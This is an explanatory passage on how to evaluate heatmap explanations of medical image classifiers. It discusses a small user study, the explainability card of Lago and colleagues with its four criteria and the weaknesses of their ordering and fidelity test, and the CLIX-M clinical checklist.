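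The participants' priorities often conflicted. The biologist wanted heatmaps with few bright features, because her colleagues would otherwise have to check hundreds of amino acids. A developer of heatmap methods wanted to see every relevant feature to avoid missing a spurious one. The radiologist had never used such methods, but the attributes helped him discuss them. He cared about determinism and wrongly chosen settings, but didn't mind noise, which he was used to in medical images. In MIT EECS's *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, Boggust says that no two participants had the same priorities, even in the same role.

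These reactions are encouraging, but they come from 30- to 60-minute interviews with nine people, four of them from the researchers' own professional network. The study did not test whether people with cards choose more faithful heatmaps or make better decisions. One participant wanted results for his specific use, which a general card can't provide, so a supplier should add test results for the product's own model and images.

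Lago and colleagues propose a newer form for medical devices, the explainability card. It describes the method, its intended use, its limitations and how the developer validated it. It then reports four criteria:

1. Consistency is whether the heatmap stays similar after small changes to the image, such as noise or a slight rotation.
2. Plausibility is measured against expert annotations.
3. Fidelity is their term for faithfulness.
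4. Usefulness is whether it helps people do the task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues want developers to assess the criteria in this order and to involve medical experts only after a method has passed the first three. However, a method that correctly shows a classifier relying on a hospital's marker would fail on plausibility before anyone tested its fidelity. They themselves describe a heatmap that marks patient information in the background as implausible but possibly faithful. That may be the most important heatmap for an auditor, so suppliers should report both plausibility and fidelity results and not use plausibility as a filter.

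Their fidelity test also needs careful interpretation. In one example, removing the brightest region changed the heatmap a great deal but not the prediction, and they take this as a sign of higher fidelity. But an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the prediction depended on that region.

Lago and colleagues wrote the proposal for convolutional networks and clinical users. They demonstrated the first three criteria on synthetic mammograms, but did not test usefulness with clinicians. A supplier could use the form for a ViT, but would have to justify its own pass thresholds because the proposal sets none.

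Another option for clinical software is the checklist in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 items on clinical, machine-learning and decision attributes, according to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*. Brankovic and colleagues call it a first step that needs prospective validation in clinical settings, so a completed checklist can't yet replace tests on the supplier's own model.
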